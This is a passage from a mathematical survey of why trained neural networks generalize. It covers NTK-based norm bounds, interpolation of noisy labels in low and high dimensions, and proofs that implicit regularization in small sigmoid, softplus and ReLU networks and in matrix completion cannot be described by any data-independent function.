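The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. Halving the bound takes four times as many examples.

Zhang and colleagues give a bound of the same form in their letter. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training inputs,

mean squared error ≤ C (Q²/√n) (2 + 4√(2 ln(4/δ)))

where Q² is the squared frequency norm of the target and C depends only on the rates γ. An earlier bound by Luo and colleagues has Q in place of Q², which can't be right in general. Multiplying the target by 10 multiplies the trained function by 10 and its squared error by 100, but it multiplies their bound only by 10, so the bound fails for large enough targets. Their proof uses the complexity of the functions where it needs that of the squared losses, and so loses a factor proportional to Q.

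Both bounds require noise-free labels, a target of finite norm, and training inputs drawn independently from the same distribution as the new inputs. The rates must also have a finite sum, because k(x, x) is the sum of the rates over all frequencies. The formula for the ReLU rates is infinite at frequency zero, but the rates at all other frequencies have a finite sum. With frequency zero left out, the norm doesn't include the target's mean, so Luo and colleagues add the target's largest absolute value to the bound.

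If the initial output f₀ is not zero, Q is the norm of f* − f₀. With standard random initialization and two or more input dimensions, Q is infinite for every target of finite norm, so the bound gives no information.

### The bound in the two-frequency example

The trained function 0.8 cos x + 0.2 cos 3x has a squared norm of 0.8, which is less than that of either target, as the argument requires.

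| Target | Squared norm of the target | Squared norm of the trained function | Difference | Mean squared error on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos x | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| cos 3x | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.64 |

By Pythagoras' theorem, the difference between the two squared norms is the squared norm of the error f* − f∞. Here both errors are multiples of cos x − cos 3x, so the mean squared error, like the difference, is 16 times as large for cos 3x. The norm of the trained function is the same in both rows, so it doesn't determine how large the error is.

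For random inputs, B² = 5/4 and the bound is 10/√n for cos x and 40/√n for cos 3x. The bound ranks the two targets correctly but is very loose. Two random inputs almost always determine both parameters, so the actual error is zero from the second example on, while the bound for cos x is still 0.1 after 10,000 examples.

### Sine waves, parity and images

Luo and colleagues tested the qualitative prediction that error rises with the target's norm. They trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden neurons on 20 evenly spaced samples of sin 2πvx between 0 and 1. The norm of this target increases with the frequency v. The error at 500 test points also rose with v, even though the samples were dense enough to identify every frequency they used.

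In their letter, Zhang and colleagues gave two further illustrations. The first was the parity function, which is the product of ten inputs that each equal −1 or 1. Changing the sign of any input changes the sign of the product, so parity has the highest possible frequency in every direction. A fully connected network reached 100% accuracy on the training data but only 38% on the test data, where guessing would give 50%. A result below chance is plausible for a network biased towards smooth functions, because all the nearest neighbours of an input have the opposite label, and copying a neighbour's label gives the wrong answer.

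The second illustration was a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Its test accuracy was 68%, compared with 10% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues measured the frequencies of the labels along the direction in which the images vary most and found that low frequencies dominate. They consider this natural, since a small change to an image rarely changes what it shows.

The two results are consistent with the theory but do not test the bound. The letter does not show that either network was in the linear regime, and it reports no norm for either target. Frequencies along one direction also reveal little about a function of 3,072 pixel values.

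The bound helps explain why networks that can fit random labels still predict well when trained on real ones. The smallest squared kernel norm needed to fit random labels of 1 and −1 is, on average, the trace of K⁻¹, which is at least n/B². With this norm, the bound is at least 8√n, which grows with the number of examples and guarantees nothing. A structured target can have a fixed norm, and the bound then shrinks as the number of examples grows.

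### Noisy labels

If the labels contain noise, the target no longer fits the data, so it is not among the functions that training selects from, and the first step of the argument fails. The smallest-norm fit is the sum of the fit to the target's values and the fit to the noise. If the noise has mean zero and variance σ², the total mean squared error is the sum of the mean squared errors of these two parts.

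In the two-frequency example, noise of size ε at x = 0 adds ε(0.8 cos x + 0.2 cos 3x) to the trained function. The mean squared error for the target cos x rises from 0.04 to 0.04 + 0.34σ².

More data need not average the noise out, as the linear spline shows. At a fraction u of the way from one training input to the next, the spline predicts a weighted average of their two noisy labels, with weights 1 − u and u. The noise in this prediction has variance ((1 − u)² + u²)σ², which averages ⅔σ² over the interval. More examples shorten the intervals but leave this average unchanged. For evenly spaced inputs, the cubic spline has a higher average variance, about 0.87σ².

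Overfitting is called benign if this extra error goes to zero as data accumulate, tempered if it approaches a finite, nonzero value, as here, and catastrophic if it grows without limit.

### Why interpolation fails in a fixed dimension

Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved a similar result for the kernel e^(−c‖x − x'‖), where c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. In any fixed odd dimension, the error of the smallest-norm fit to noisy labels stays above a positive constant, with probability approaching 1 as n grows. The result holds for every c at once, so choosing c after seeing the data doesn't help.

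With n examples in d dimensions, neighbouring inputs are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. At each training input, the fit differs from the target by the noise in the label. If the kernel is at least as wide as the spacing, the fit needs at least roughly that distance to return to the target, so it is wrong in a ball of volume about 1/n around each input. Together, the n balls fill a fraction of the space that doesn't shrink as n grows. If the kernel is much narrower than the spacing, the fit is a narrow bump at each input and almost zero in between, so it misses the target there.

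In *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, Buchholz (2022) extended the result to all fixed dimensions and to kernels whose Fourier transform is (1 + ‖ξ‖²)^(−s), with s between d/2 and 3d/4. The Laplace kernel has s = (d + 1)/2, so its transform falls as 1/‖ξ‖^(d+1), the same power that dominates a wide ReLU network's rates at high frequencies. This suggests that such networks also keep a constant error if they fit noisy labels exactly in a fixed dimension.

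Buchholz conjectures that smoother kernels fail too, but the proof doesn't cover them. For s above d, the norm of the fit depends on the distance between the closest pair of inputs instead of the typical spacing.

A real network only approximately minimizes the norm, and Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* that this does not help much. They measure smoothness by the size of a function's derivatives up to order k and consider every interpolating function whose norm is at most a fixed multiple of the minimum. The error of all these functions stays above a constant that depends on the multiple but not on the number of training examples n. With three inputs, squared derivatives and k = 2, for example, doubling the allowed norm lowers this bound by a factor of 64.

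Yang (2025) notes in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* that kernel ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the norm, can achieve the best possible error rates with the same kernel. This requires suitable smoothness assumptions and a penalty that shrinks at the right speed as n grows. Yang also proves that interpolation does worse still when the error measure includes roughness. For many common kernels, the fit fails to approach the target in any norm even slightly stronger than the mean square.

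### Why noise can be harmless in high dimensions

The results differ if the input dimension grows with the number of examples. Rakhlin and Zhai summarize earlier work by Liang and Rakhlin, who found that the kernel's curvature can then act as a regularizer.

One example is the kernel e^(x·x'/d) on inputs with d independent coordinates of mean zero and variance 1. For two different inputs, x·x'/d is close to zero, so the kernel is close to its linear approximation, 1 + x·x'/d. For an input paired with itself, x·x/d is close to 1, so the kernel is about 2.72 while the linear approximation is about 2. The kernel matrix is therefore approximately that of linear regression plus 0.72 on the diagonal, and a ridge penalty adds a constant to the diagonal in the same way. A new input differs from every training input, so its kernel values with them don't include the extra 0.72. The fitted function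 passes through every noisy label but behaves like a penalized linear fit away from the training inputs.

High dimension also restricts what the method can learn. *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* cites results that, with d-dimensional inputs and n = d^l examples, where l > 1, kernel methods can fit at most a polynomial of degree l. With 1,000-dimensional inputs and a million examples, the limit is degree 2.

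### Learning curves from eigenvalues

A learning curve gives the error as a function of the number of examples. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan derived approximate curves for kernel regression in 2020 with methods from statistical physics, and Simon and colleagues later gave them a simple form. Let λᵢ be the kernel's eigenvalues for the distribution of the inputs and cᵢ the target's coefficients in the eigenfunctions. An interpolating fit recovers a fraction

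Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ)

of each component on average, where ρ is the number for which the fractions add up to n. The predicted mean squared error against the true function is

(Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² cᵢ² + σ²) / (1 − Σᵢ Lᵢ²/n) − σ²

The first sum is small if the target lies mostly in components with large eigenvalues. The denominator determines how much the noise matters.

Suppose the target lies entirely in ten components with eigenvalue 1, another 100,000 components have eigenvalue 0.0001, and there are 1,000 noisy examples. Then ρ is about 0.01. The fit recovers 99% of each of the ten large components and about 1% of each small one. The noise adds only 0.02σ² to the error, even though the fit matches every noisy label. The small components fit the noise at the training inputs and contribute little elsewhere.

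If the eigenvalues instead fall as 1/i², as they do for the linear spline, the formula gives an extra error of σ² for any large n, while the exact value is ⅔σ². The formula correctly predicts that the extra error doesn't vanish as n grows, but it treats the eigenfunctions' values at the training inputs as independent Gaussian numbers, which is a poor approximation when there is only one input variable.

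The example with 100,000 small components also shows that the norm bound above can't explain harmless interpolation. Fitting the noise requires a squared norm of about 100σ², and k(x, x) is about 20. The bound 8B²Q²/√n is then about 500σ², while fitting the noise adds only 0.02σ² to the test error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, proved a stronger result for a noisy linear regression problem in which the smallest-norm fit approaches the best possible predictor. In that problem, no uniform bound on the gap between training and test error over a whole norm ball can show any learning. But they argue that a uniform bound can explain the success if it covers only the functions in the ball that fit the training data exactly.

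With real data, one can check the match between kernel and target on the training set. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) defines the alignment of the label vector Y with a unit eigenvector u as (Y · u)²/‖Y‖². The alignments with all eigenvectors add up to 1. For the two-frequency model with training inputs 0 and π/3, the kernel matrix has eigenvalues of about 1.33 and 0.42. The alignment with the first eigenvector is 97% for the labels from cos x and 22% for those from cos 3x. Dividing the squared component of Y along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue and summing gives 1 for cos x and 4 for cos 3x, the squared norms of the two targets. *On Kernel Eigen-alignments of KRR* (2026) traces the idea of alignment to work from 2001, before the NTK was introduced.

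### Penalizing the distance from initialization

If the labels are noisy and the dimension is not high enough to make interpolation harmless, an explicit penalty can prevent the network from fitting the noise. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Generalization of Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, proposed minimizing

½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)² + (α/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

In the linear regime and with zero initial output, gradient descent then converges to k(x, X)(K + αI)⁻¹Y, which is kernel ridge regression with the NTK. It fits a fraction λ/(λ + α) of a label pattern with eigenvalue λ, so it fits very little of patterns whose eigenvalues are far below α.

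Their second method gives every training example its own extra parameter bᵢ, which starts at zero, and fits the label with f(xᵢ, θ) + √α bᵢ. It discards the bᵢ after training. Each extra parameter affects only its own example, so their combined effect is to add α to the diagonal of the kernel matrix. In the linear regime, both methods produce the same θ at every step of gradient descent. The enlarged model still fits every noisy label, but the extra parameters absorb part of the noise, much as the surplus on the diagonal does in high dimensions.

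Hu, Li and Yu also bounded the error on the true labels for losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the output. Apart from constants and terms that vanish as n grows, the bound is

√α · √(YᵀK⁻¹Y/n) + σ/√α

where Y now contains the true labels, which the learner never sees. The first term grows with the penalty because a strong penalty also suppresses the signal, and the second falls because less noise gets through. If the target has norm Q, then YᵀK⁻¹Y is at most Q² for any number of examples. Choosing α proportional to √n makes both terms shrink as n^(−1/4). With clean labels and no penalty, the corresponding bound shrinks as n^(−1/2), so this guarantee pays for its robustness to noise with a slower rate.

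They tested the methods on pairs of image classes with some labels flipped. On 1,000 handwritten fives and eights, both methods had much higher test accuracy than plain gradient descent and did about as well as early stopping. They also trained a convolutional network with stochastic gradient descent on airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels flipped. There, the extra parameters beat early stopping by about one percentage point and also beat the distance penalty. The equivalence theorem doesn't cover this case, and the weights moved farther under the distance penalty than with the extra parameters.

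### Distance as a measure of complexity

The distance from initialization might also explain good predictions when there is no penalty. *Generalization in Deep Networks* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) argues that a measure of complexity should start from the network's random initial parameters, not from the origin. An untrained network has about the same error on training and test data because it hasn't seen either. But in a deep network, the product of the squared sizes of the weight matrices grows rapidly with width, so a measure based on the size of the weights would assign a large complexity to a wide network even before training.

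They trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both the cross-entropy and the squared loss. The distance from initialization mostly stayed constant or fell as the networks got wider, with at most a slight, logarithmic increase at very large widths. The distance rose with the share of wrong labels, and rose more steeply when there were more examples. Hu, Li and Yu found the same dependence on label noise and sample size, and no effect of width once the network was wide enough.

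In the linear regime, if the network's output starts at zero, the squared distance the weights move to fit the training data is YᵀK⁻¹Y, where Y is the vector of labels and K is the kernel matrix on the training inputs. K approaches a fixed matrix as the width grows. Independent label noise with variance σ² adds σ² times the trace of K⁻¹ to the squared distance on average, and this trace increases with every new training example.

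Nagarajan and Kolter left open whether the distance from initialization is enough to explain good predictions. They proved that networks with linear activations within a given distance of their initialization have a complexity that does not grow with width, but had no such proof for nonlinear networks. The bound QB/√n, where Q is the distance, provides such a proof for linearized networks.

Their measurements also show a limit of this explanation. Even with correct labels, the distance grew with the number of examples, typically as n^0.25 to n^0.4, whereas it should level off for a target of finite norm in the linear regime. With this growth, the squared-loss bound, Q²/√n, stays constant at best and grows as n^0.3 at worst. For a loss with bounded slope, the relevant quantity is Q/√n, which falls as n grows. But if the distance grows as n^0.4, halving Q/√n takes about 1,000 times as many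 examples.

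## Data-independent functions and their limits

Gradient flow on a linearized network ends at the interpolating solution closest to initialization, so a single function of the parameters, their distance from initialization, describes the result of training on every data set. If other networks had such a function, one could study it instead of the training process. Several papers have proved that no such function exists for some very small networks.

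### What counts as a characterization

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues made precise the question of whether a function that ignores the data can select the same solution as gradient flow. As the first section described, they treat an implicit regularization as a map from methods that minimize the loss to gradient flows. An explicit regularization maps the same methods to ones that minimize a different objective, such as the loss plus a penalty.

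Let M(S) be the set of parameter settings with the lowest loss on a data set S, and let θ∞ be the limit of gradient flow from θ₀. A function G(θ, θ₀) characterizes the implicit regularization if, for every S and θ₀, θ∞ is the only minimizer of G(θ, θ₀) over M(S). It does so in the weak sense if θ∞ is a minimizer but not necessarily the only one.

G may depend on the architecture, the activation, the loss, the optimizer and θ₀, but not on S. Otherwise the question would be trivial, because G could be the distance from θ to the point where gradient flow on S ends. That function always has the right minimizer, but evaluating it requires training the network first.

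The weak sense is also easy to satisfy, because if G is constant, every solution minimizes it, including the one that training reaches. In the two-frequency example with x = 0, y = 1, a constant G has the same value at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4), so we can't use it to tell which of them training reaches. Weak characterizations are therefore only interesting if G is not constant.

The linear regime satisfies the full definition with G(θ, θ₀) = ‖θ − θ₀‖, because the nearest solution is unique. The output distance works equally well for functions, because its kernel depends on the architecture and θ₀ but not on the training data. The kernel's eigenvalues change with the input distribution, but the kernel norm doesn't, because it is the length of the shortest parameter change that produces a given function.

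A network of finite width satisfies the definition only approximately, and not on every data set. For example, if we multiply all the labels by a large enough number, the output must change so much to fit them that the linearization is no longer reliable.

A network can also violate the nearest-solution rule and still have a data-independent function. For example, in the model f = uvx, gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant on every data set. Starting from (u, v) = (2, 0), it therefore stays on the curve u² − v² = 4 with u > 0, which meets each solution set uv = c exactly once. Among the solutions, the trained one is thus the only minimizer of the function that is 0 on this curve and 1 elsewhere. Some larger nonlinear models also have exact functions, and *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) studies how an explicit penalty can change such a function during training.

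### Two data sets that share two solutions

Suppose that gradient flow from θ₀ ends at A on one data set and at a different point B on another, and that A and B both fit both data sets. On the first data set training selects A although B was available, so G must satisfy

G(A, θ₀) < G(B, θ₀)

The second data set requires the opposite inequality. No function can satisfy both, so no data-independent function characterizes the implicit regularization. In the weak sense, the two values must be equal, so G can't explain either choice. Zhang and colleagues call this the two-point overlapping mechanism. A longer cycle leads to the same contradiction, for example if training selects A over B on one data set, B over C on another and C over A on a third.

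This can't happen in a linear model. If gradient flow from θ₀ ends at A and B fits the same data, then A − θ₀ is perpendicular to B − A. Likewise, if gradient flow on the second data set ends at B and A fits that data, then B − θ₀ is perpendicular to B − A. Subtracting the first vector from the second gives B − A, which must then be perpendicular to itself, so it is zero and A = B. For instance, the examples (0, 1) and (π, −1) have the same line of solutions in the two-frequency model, and training from zero on either one ends at (0.8, 0.4).

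Zhang and colleagues found an overlap in a network with one hidden sigmoid neuron,

f(x) = a / (1 + e^(−wx))

With a single training example (x, y), the solutions form the curve a = y(1 + e^(−wx)). For the examples (1, 1) and (12.307, 1.400), the two curves cross near (w, a) = (0.08, 1.92) and (0.92, 1.40). Gradient flow starting from (0.922, 2.868) ends near the first crossing when run on the first example and near the second crossing when run on the second.

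This happens because the sigmoid is steep for small inputs and almost flat for large ones. On the first example, wx starts at about 0.9, so changing either parameter changes the output, and training changes both. On the second example, wx is about 11, so changing w has almost no effect on the output. Training therefore lowers a and leaves w nearly unchanged.

One can check the overlap without a simulation. Dividing the gradient equation for a by the one for w shows that gradient flow keeps

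a²/2 − w/x − e^(wx)/x²

constant. The coordinates of the published start are slightly off: for these two examples, the paths end exactly at the crossings if training starts near (0.917, 2.865). From there, the first crossing is at a distance of 1.26 and the second at 1.46. On the second example, training therefore ends at the farther of the two solutions.

The conserved quantity here contains x, so the parameters follow different curves for different training inputs. For f = uvx, they follow the same curve on every data set because the conserved quantity, u² − v², doesn't involve the input.

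### Activations built to order

Zhang and colleagues also gave a recipe for producing overlaps. Training on a single example uses the activation only at the values that w·x takes along the path, so one can choose its values elsewhere to make training on a second example end at another shared solution. In this way they constructed activations with any number of continuous derivatives for which no data-independent function exists.

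Repeating the construction for an infinite sequence of examples gives a stronger result, because the endpoints can then come arbitrarily close to every point of some region. A weak-sense G must have the same value at every endpoint, so if G is continuous, it is constant on that region. For another constructed activation, every continuously differentiable G that depends only on θ − θ₀ must be constant everywhere.

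Nobody would use these activations in practice, so the sigmoid example is more informative about ordinary networks, but its two training inputs differ by a factor of 12. For networks with one input variable, Zhang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, two examples that are very close together and share one solution do not share a second one nearby. Such an overlap therefore depends on the shape of the activation over a wide range, and a function that works for a restricted class of data sets may still exist.

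### One solution reached from several directions

A second argument needs only one shared endpoint, but it assumes that G is continuously differentiable. Take a neuron with the softplus activation, a smooth version of ReLU:

f(x) = a log(1 + e^(wx))

Suppose training starts at (w, a) = (0.3, 1) on a single example whose label is minus the initial output at x. Changing the sign of a fits this example exactly, and Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient flow ends at the resulting point, (0.3, −1), for every input x. As with the sigmoid, a²/2 minus some function of w stays constant along the path. The point (0.3, −1) satisfies this condition and fits the example, and it is the only solution on the path.

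The solution curves for different inputs all pass through (0.3, −1), but with different slopes, about 0.42 for x = 0.6 and 1.14 for x = 1.8. The endpoint minimizes G(θ, θ₀) along each curve, so the derivative of G is zero there in both tangent directions. These two directions span the plane, so the gradient of G with respect to θ is also zero there.

This rules out the distance from initialization even in the weak sense, because the gradient of ‖θ − θ₀‖² at (0.3, −1) is (0, −4). It also rules out every strictly convex function. If the label instead equals the initial output, training never moves, and the solution curves through θ₀ also have different slopes. The gradient of G is then zero at θ₀ as well as at (0.3, −1), whereas a strictly convex function can have zero gradient at only one point. (Zhang and colleagues' own proof compares endpoints from two different starts, which isn't sufficient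 because G may change with the start. Using θ₀ itself closes this gap.)

The argument works for any differentiable activation that is positive and strictly increasing, including the sigmoid. If G depends only on θ − θ₀, it must also be constant over displacements that change only the output weight, because its gradient is zero at (0, −2a₀) for every nonzero starting weight a₀.

Zhang and colleagues extend these results to networks with several hidden neurons, but this extension is doubtful because their proof assumes that all output weights change sign together. For an input close to zero, all output weights move at almost the same speed, so weights of 1 and 3 end near −3 and −1 instead of −1 and −3.

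### A single ReLU neuron

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, studied an even simpler network, a single neuron σ(w·x) with no output weight. If the activation σ is strictly increasing and training reaches zero loss, the nearest-solution rule holds exactly. Zero loss means σ(w·xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, which is equivalent to the linear equations w·xᵢ = σ⁻¹(yᵢ). Training also moves w only along linear combinations of the inputs xᵢ, so the projection argument for linear models applies. The rule therefore holds for a single sigmoid neuron, but it no longer holds once a trainable output weight is added.

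ReLU is not strictly increasing, because it is zero for all negative inputs. An example with label 0 requires only that w·x ≤ 0, and once this holds, the example no longer affects training. It may, however, have affected training earlier. Vardi and Shamir used three training examples in three dimensions:

- input (3, −1, 0) with label 16
- input (4, 2, 0) with label 18
- input (0, γ, γ) with label 0

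The first two examples require w = (5, −1, s) for some s. Every s ≤ 0 also satisfies the third example for any γ ≥ 0, and the smallest-norm solution has s = 0.

When the weights start at zero, the first two examples initially push the second weight up, although its final value is −1. If γ > 0, this makes the output on the third example positive, and training then lowers the second and third weights. Later, the second weight becomes negative and the third example's output drops to zero. After that, nothing moves the third weight back to zero, and how far it has fallen by then depends on γ.

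| γ | Final third weight s | Norm in excess of the smallest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 | about 0.003% |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 | about 0.02% |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 | about 0.08% |

These small differences rule out any useful function. Suppose G satisfies the weak sense when training starts at zero. All four endpoints fit all four data sets, so G must have the same value at each. Rotating the inputs rotates the training path, and rescaling the labels rescales it. G therefore stays the same when we move from any nonzero w in a perpendicular direction by a certain fixed fraction of ‖w‖.

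Two nearby points of equal length can reach a common third point by such steps, so G can depend only on the length of w. Each step increases the length by a fixed factor, so G takes the same value at a sequence of lengths that grows without limit. G can't vary between those lengths, because w minimizes G along the whole ray that starts at w in the direction of the step. G is therefore constant everywhere except possibly at zero. The proof works in three or more dimensions.

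This result is stronger than the one for the sigmoid network because it rules out any informative function, even in the weak sense. It depends on the convention that ReLU has a positive derivative at zero, which Vardi and Shamir adopt because a neuron that starts at w = 0 would otherwise never move.

They also proved a positive result. For any nondecreasing activation, including ReLU, gradient flow that reaches zero loss moves at most twice as far from its start as the nearest solution w*. To see this, write the rate of change of ½‖w − w*‖² as

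−Σᵢ (σ(w·xᵢ) − σ(w*·xᵢ)) σ'(w·xᵢ) (w·xᵢ − w*·xᵢ)

Because σ never decreases, the first and last factors in each term never have opposite signs. Since σ' is also never negative, the distance to w* never grows during training. By the triangle inequality, the endpoint is then at most twice as far from the start as w* is.

The distance from initialization is thus still a useful approximate description of a ReLU neuron, although no exact one exists. A bound on the norm within a factor of 2 still gives the standard guarantees on new data, weakened only by a constant factor.

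With a trainable output weight v, the network becomes v max(0, w·x), and gradient flow keeps ‖w‖² − v² constant. Training that starts close to zero therefore ends with ‖w‖ and |v| almost equal. Vardi and Shamir argue that a data-independent function can capture only this preference for balance, because it must be constant over all balanced parameters other than zero. Their argument depends on an assumption about where training ends on two particular data sets, which they supported with experiments but did not prove. Balance also does little to restrict the network's predictions. Multiplying w by a positive number and dividing v by it doesn't change the output, so any function of this form with v > 0 can be written with balanced parameters.

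### Norms in matrix completion

Matrix completion is the task of predicting the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. One can write the matrix as a product W = W_L ⋯ W₁ and train the factors by gradient descent, which amounts to training a deep linear network. From small initial weights, this tends to produce low-rank matrices. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that training two factors minimizes the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues later conjectured that no norm describes the result.

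Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the dispute with a 2 × 2 matrix whose off-diagonal entries are 1 and whose lower right entry is 0. Only the upper left entry, z, is free. Minimizing any given norm keeps z within a bounded interval, and the nuclear norm is smallest at z = 0.

Every matrix that fits these entries has determinant 0·z − 1·1 = −1. But if the factors start balanced, meaning roughly that neighbouring factors match in size, gradient flow can't change the sign of the determinant of W. A symmetric random start gives a positive determinant with probability ½, and in that case training can bring the loss toward zero only by sending z to infinity. This is because a positive determinant requires z times the lower right entry to exceed the product of the off-diagonal entries, which approaches 1. When the lower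 right entry has shrunk to 0.01, for example, z must be about 100 or more.

All norms grow without limit in this process, so a single data set rules out every norm, as well as quasi-norms, which satisfy a weaker triangle inequality. Meanwhile, the matrix becomes almost rank 1, because one singular value grows and the other shrinks. Razin and Cohen suggest that rank may describe the preference better than any norm. In their experiments, training also favoured low rank in tensor factorization, which corresponds to a type of nonlinear network. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) develops this interpretation.

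The proof rules out norms but not all data-independent functions, since rank is itself a data-independent function of the matrix. In its setting, the parameters also never reach a solution at finite values. Vardi and Shamir point out that their own proof rules out all informative functions and applies even when training converges to a finite solution.

### Convex problems

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) showed that the difficulty arises even without the nonconvex losses of nonlinear networks. In its setting, each training example is a convex function of the parameters, and the goal is to make the average over new examples small. Fitting the training examples does not guarantee this, but stochastic gradient descent provably achieves an error of order 1/√T after T examples if it uses a suitable step size and averages the parameters over all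 steps. An implicit regularizer would be a natural explanation for this success.

A data-independent regularizer is the same function for every problem. For any reasonable one, there is a convex problem on which the algorithm ends at a point where the trade-off between training loss and penalty is clearly worse than at some other point. This happens even with plain gradient descent on a single smooth convex function. Here "reasonable" excludes functions that are constant away from zero and functions that penalize isolated points but not their surroundings.

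They then let the regularizer depend on the distribution of the examples, though not on the sample that the algorithm sees. Even then, they rule out strongly convex regularizers when there are about as many parameters as examples. They also give a distribution on which the points that do at least as well as the algorithm's result in both training loss and penalty form such a large set that choosing arbitrarily among them can give poor predictions. The regularizer therefore can't explain why the algorithm's result predicts well.

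Dauber and colleagues constructed these problems as counterexamples, and none of them involves a neural network. When there are fewer parameters than examples, keeping the parameters in a bounded region already guarantees good predictions, so the argument no longer applies. The result does show that convexity alone doesn't explain why linear regression follows the nearest-solution rule, since the losses in the counterexamples are also convex. The rule needs training gradients that always span the same directions, which convexity doesn't guarantee.

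### Approximate and data-dependent descriptions

These proofs all use a few data sets on which a proposed function fails. One failure refutes a rule meant to hold exactly for every data set, but the proofs do not establish how common failures are or how much they affect predictions. In the ReLU example, the endpoint's norm exceeds the minimum by less than 0.1%. The proofs also do not carry over directly to large networks, because a single neuron can lack a data-independent function while a very wide network is close to having one.

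Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied typical data instead of specially chosen data in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*. They trained a single ReLU neuron on n random inputs whose dimension d is at least of order n², which makes the inputs nearly perpendicular to one another. Boursier and colleagues had already shown that gradient flow ends at the smallest-norm solution when the inputs are exactly perpendicular.

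A single neuron with positive output can't fit negative labels, so its best output on those examples is zero. Lai and colleagues start with small weights that make the neuron active on every example. With high probability, the examples with positive labels then stay active until the neuron fits them, and the others become inactive. If all input directions have variance 1, the distance between the final weights and the smallest-norm solution is of order √(n₋/d), where n₋ is the number of negative labels. They prove upper and lower bounds of this order, and they prove a similar result for a pair of neurons with opposite signs, which can fit all the labels.

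They describe the two solutions as very close but not identical. This is true of the absolute distance, but the smallest-norm solution also gets shorter as d grows, with length of order √(n₊/d), where n₊ is the number of positive labels. With equal numbers of positive and negative labels, the gap is therefore a roughly constant fraction of the solution's length in any dimension.

Part of this gap seems to come from the step size. The first step pushes the neuron's input below zero on the examples with negative labels. These examples then stop contributing to the gradient, so nothing corrects the overshoot. The theorem requires steps above a minimum size, and smaller steps would probably leave a smaller gap.

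The initialization also matters, because a random start can leave the neuron inactive on an example with a positive label. The neuron may then stay inactive on that example, in which case training ends without fitting it. The results of Lai and colleagues therefore support the smallest norm as an approximate description of a trained single ReLU neuron only under specific conditions.

Another possibility, which Vardi and Shamir suggest, is a function that depends on the data in some simple way. Early stopping in linear regression has one. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, use a result by Ali and colleagues for gradient descent from zero with step size η. After t steps, the parameters exactly minimize the mean squared error plus a quadratic penalty. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance s, the penalty's coefficient is

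s / ((1 − ηs)^(−t) − 1)

The coefficient depends on the inputs only through their variances and does not depend on the labels. It is easy to compute without training, unlike the trivial function that measures distance to the known endpoint.

Rudoler and colleagues estimate such penalties from trained networks. If training stops where the loss gradient is not zero, they look for the penalty whose gradient would cancel it. In linear regression with ten parameters, combining the endpoints from ten data sets recovered the predicted penalty for early stopping. But for networks trained on handwritten digits with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, a penalty proportional to the squared norm of the weights explained only a small part of the remaining gradient. Networks retrained with this penalty instead of dropout did not match the original test performance.

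This method can't determine which interpolating solution plain gradient descent reaches. The loss gradient is zero at every interpolating solution, so the method would give no penalty at any of them, even in linear regression, where training converges to the solution nearest the initialization.

Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether a preference that depends on the data helps deep networks predict well.

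## When the kernel changes during training

The kernel equation from the first section also holds outside the linear regime, provided that the kernel at the current parameters replaces the initial one:

∂f(x, t)/∂t = −Σᵢ kₜ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ, t) − yᵢ)

In the linear regime, kₜ stays at its initial value, so the architecture and initial parameters determine the kernel norm before training begins. If the parameter gradients change during training, kₜ depends on the errors made so far, and therefore on the labels. Training can then strengthen the gradient features that help fit the data, which is called feature learning. Because the kernel changes along the way, a single kernel norm chosen in advance may not describe the total change in the output.

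One can still compute a kernel from the gradients at the trained parameters. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) uses such a kernel to bound the error on new data. But that kernel is known only after training, so it doesn't predict which solution training will reach.

### From sums of squares to sums of absolute values

Woodworth and colleagues found a model whose selection rule is exact even though its kernel changes a great deal. The model is a linear predictor in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights, βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ². All the weights start at the same positive number α, so every coefficient starts at zero for any α.

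The predictor can use any fixed features, including the two waves of the running example:

f(x) = (u₁² − v₁²) cos x + ½ (u₂² − v₂²) cos 3x

Let Zᵢⱼ be the value of feature j on training example i, and let sⱼ be the sum of the training errors, each multiplied by Zᵢⱼ. Under the squared loss, gradient flow reads

duⱼ/dt = −2sⱼuⱼ and dvⱼ/dt = 2sⱼvⱼ

Each weight changes at a speed proportional to its own size, so it grows or shrinks exponentially. Writing cⱼ for −4 times the integral of sⱼ over time, we get uⱼ² = α²e^(cⱼ) and vⱼ² = α²e^(−cⱼ), and therefore

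βⱼ = 2α² sinh cⱼ

The numbers cⱼ form a vector Zᵀν, where ν has one entry per training example. In ordinary linear regression started from zero, the coefficients have the form Zᵀν, which is why they minimize the sum of their squares. Here the coefficients are a nonlinear function of such a vector, so they minimize a different quantity.

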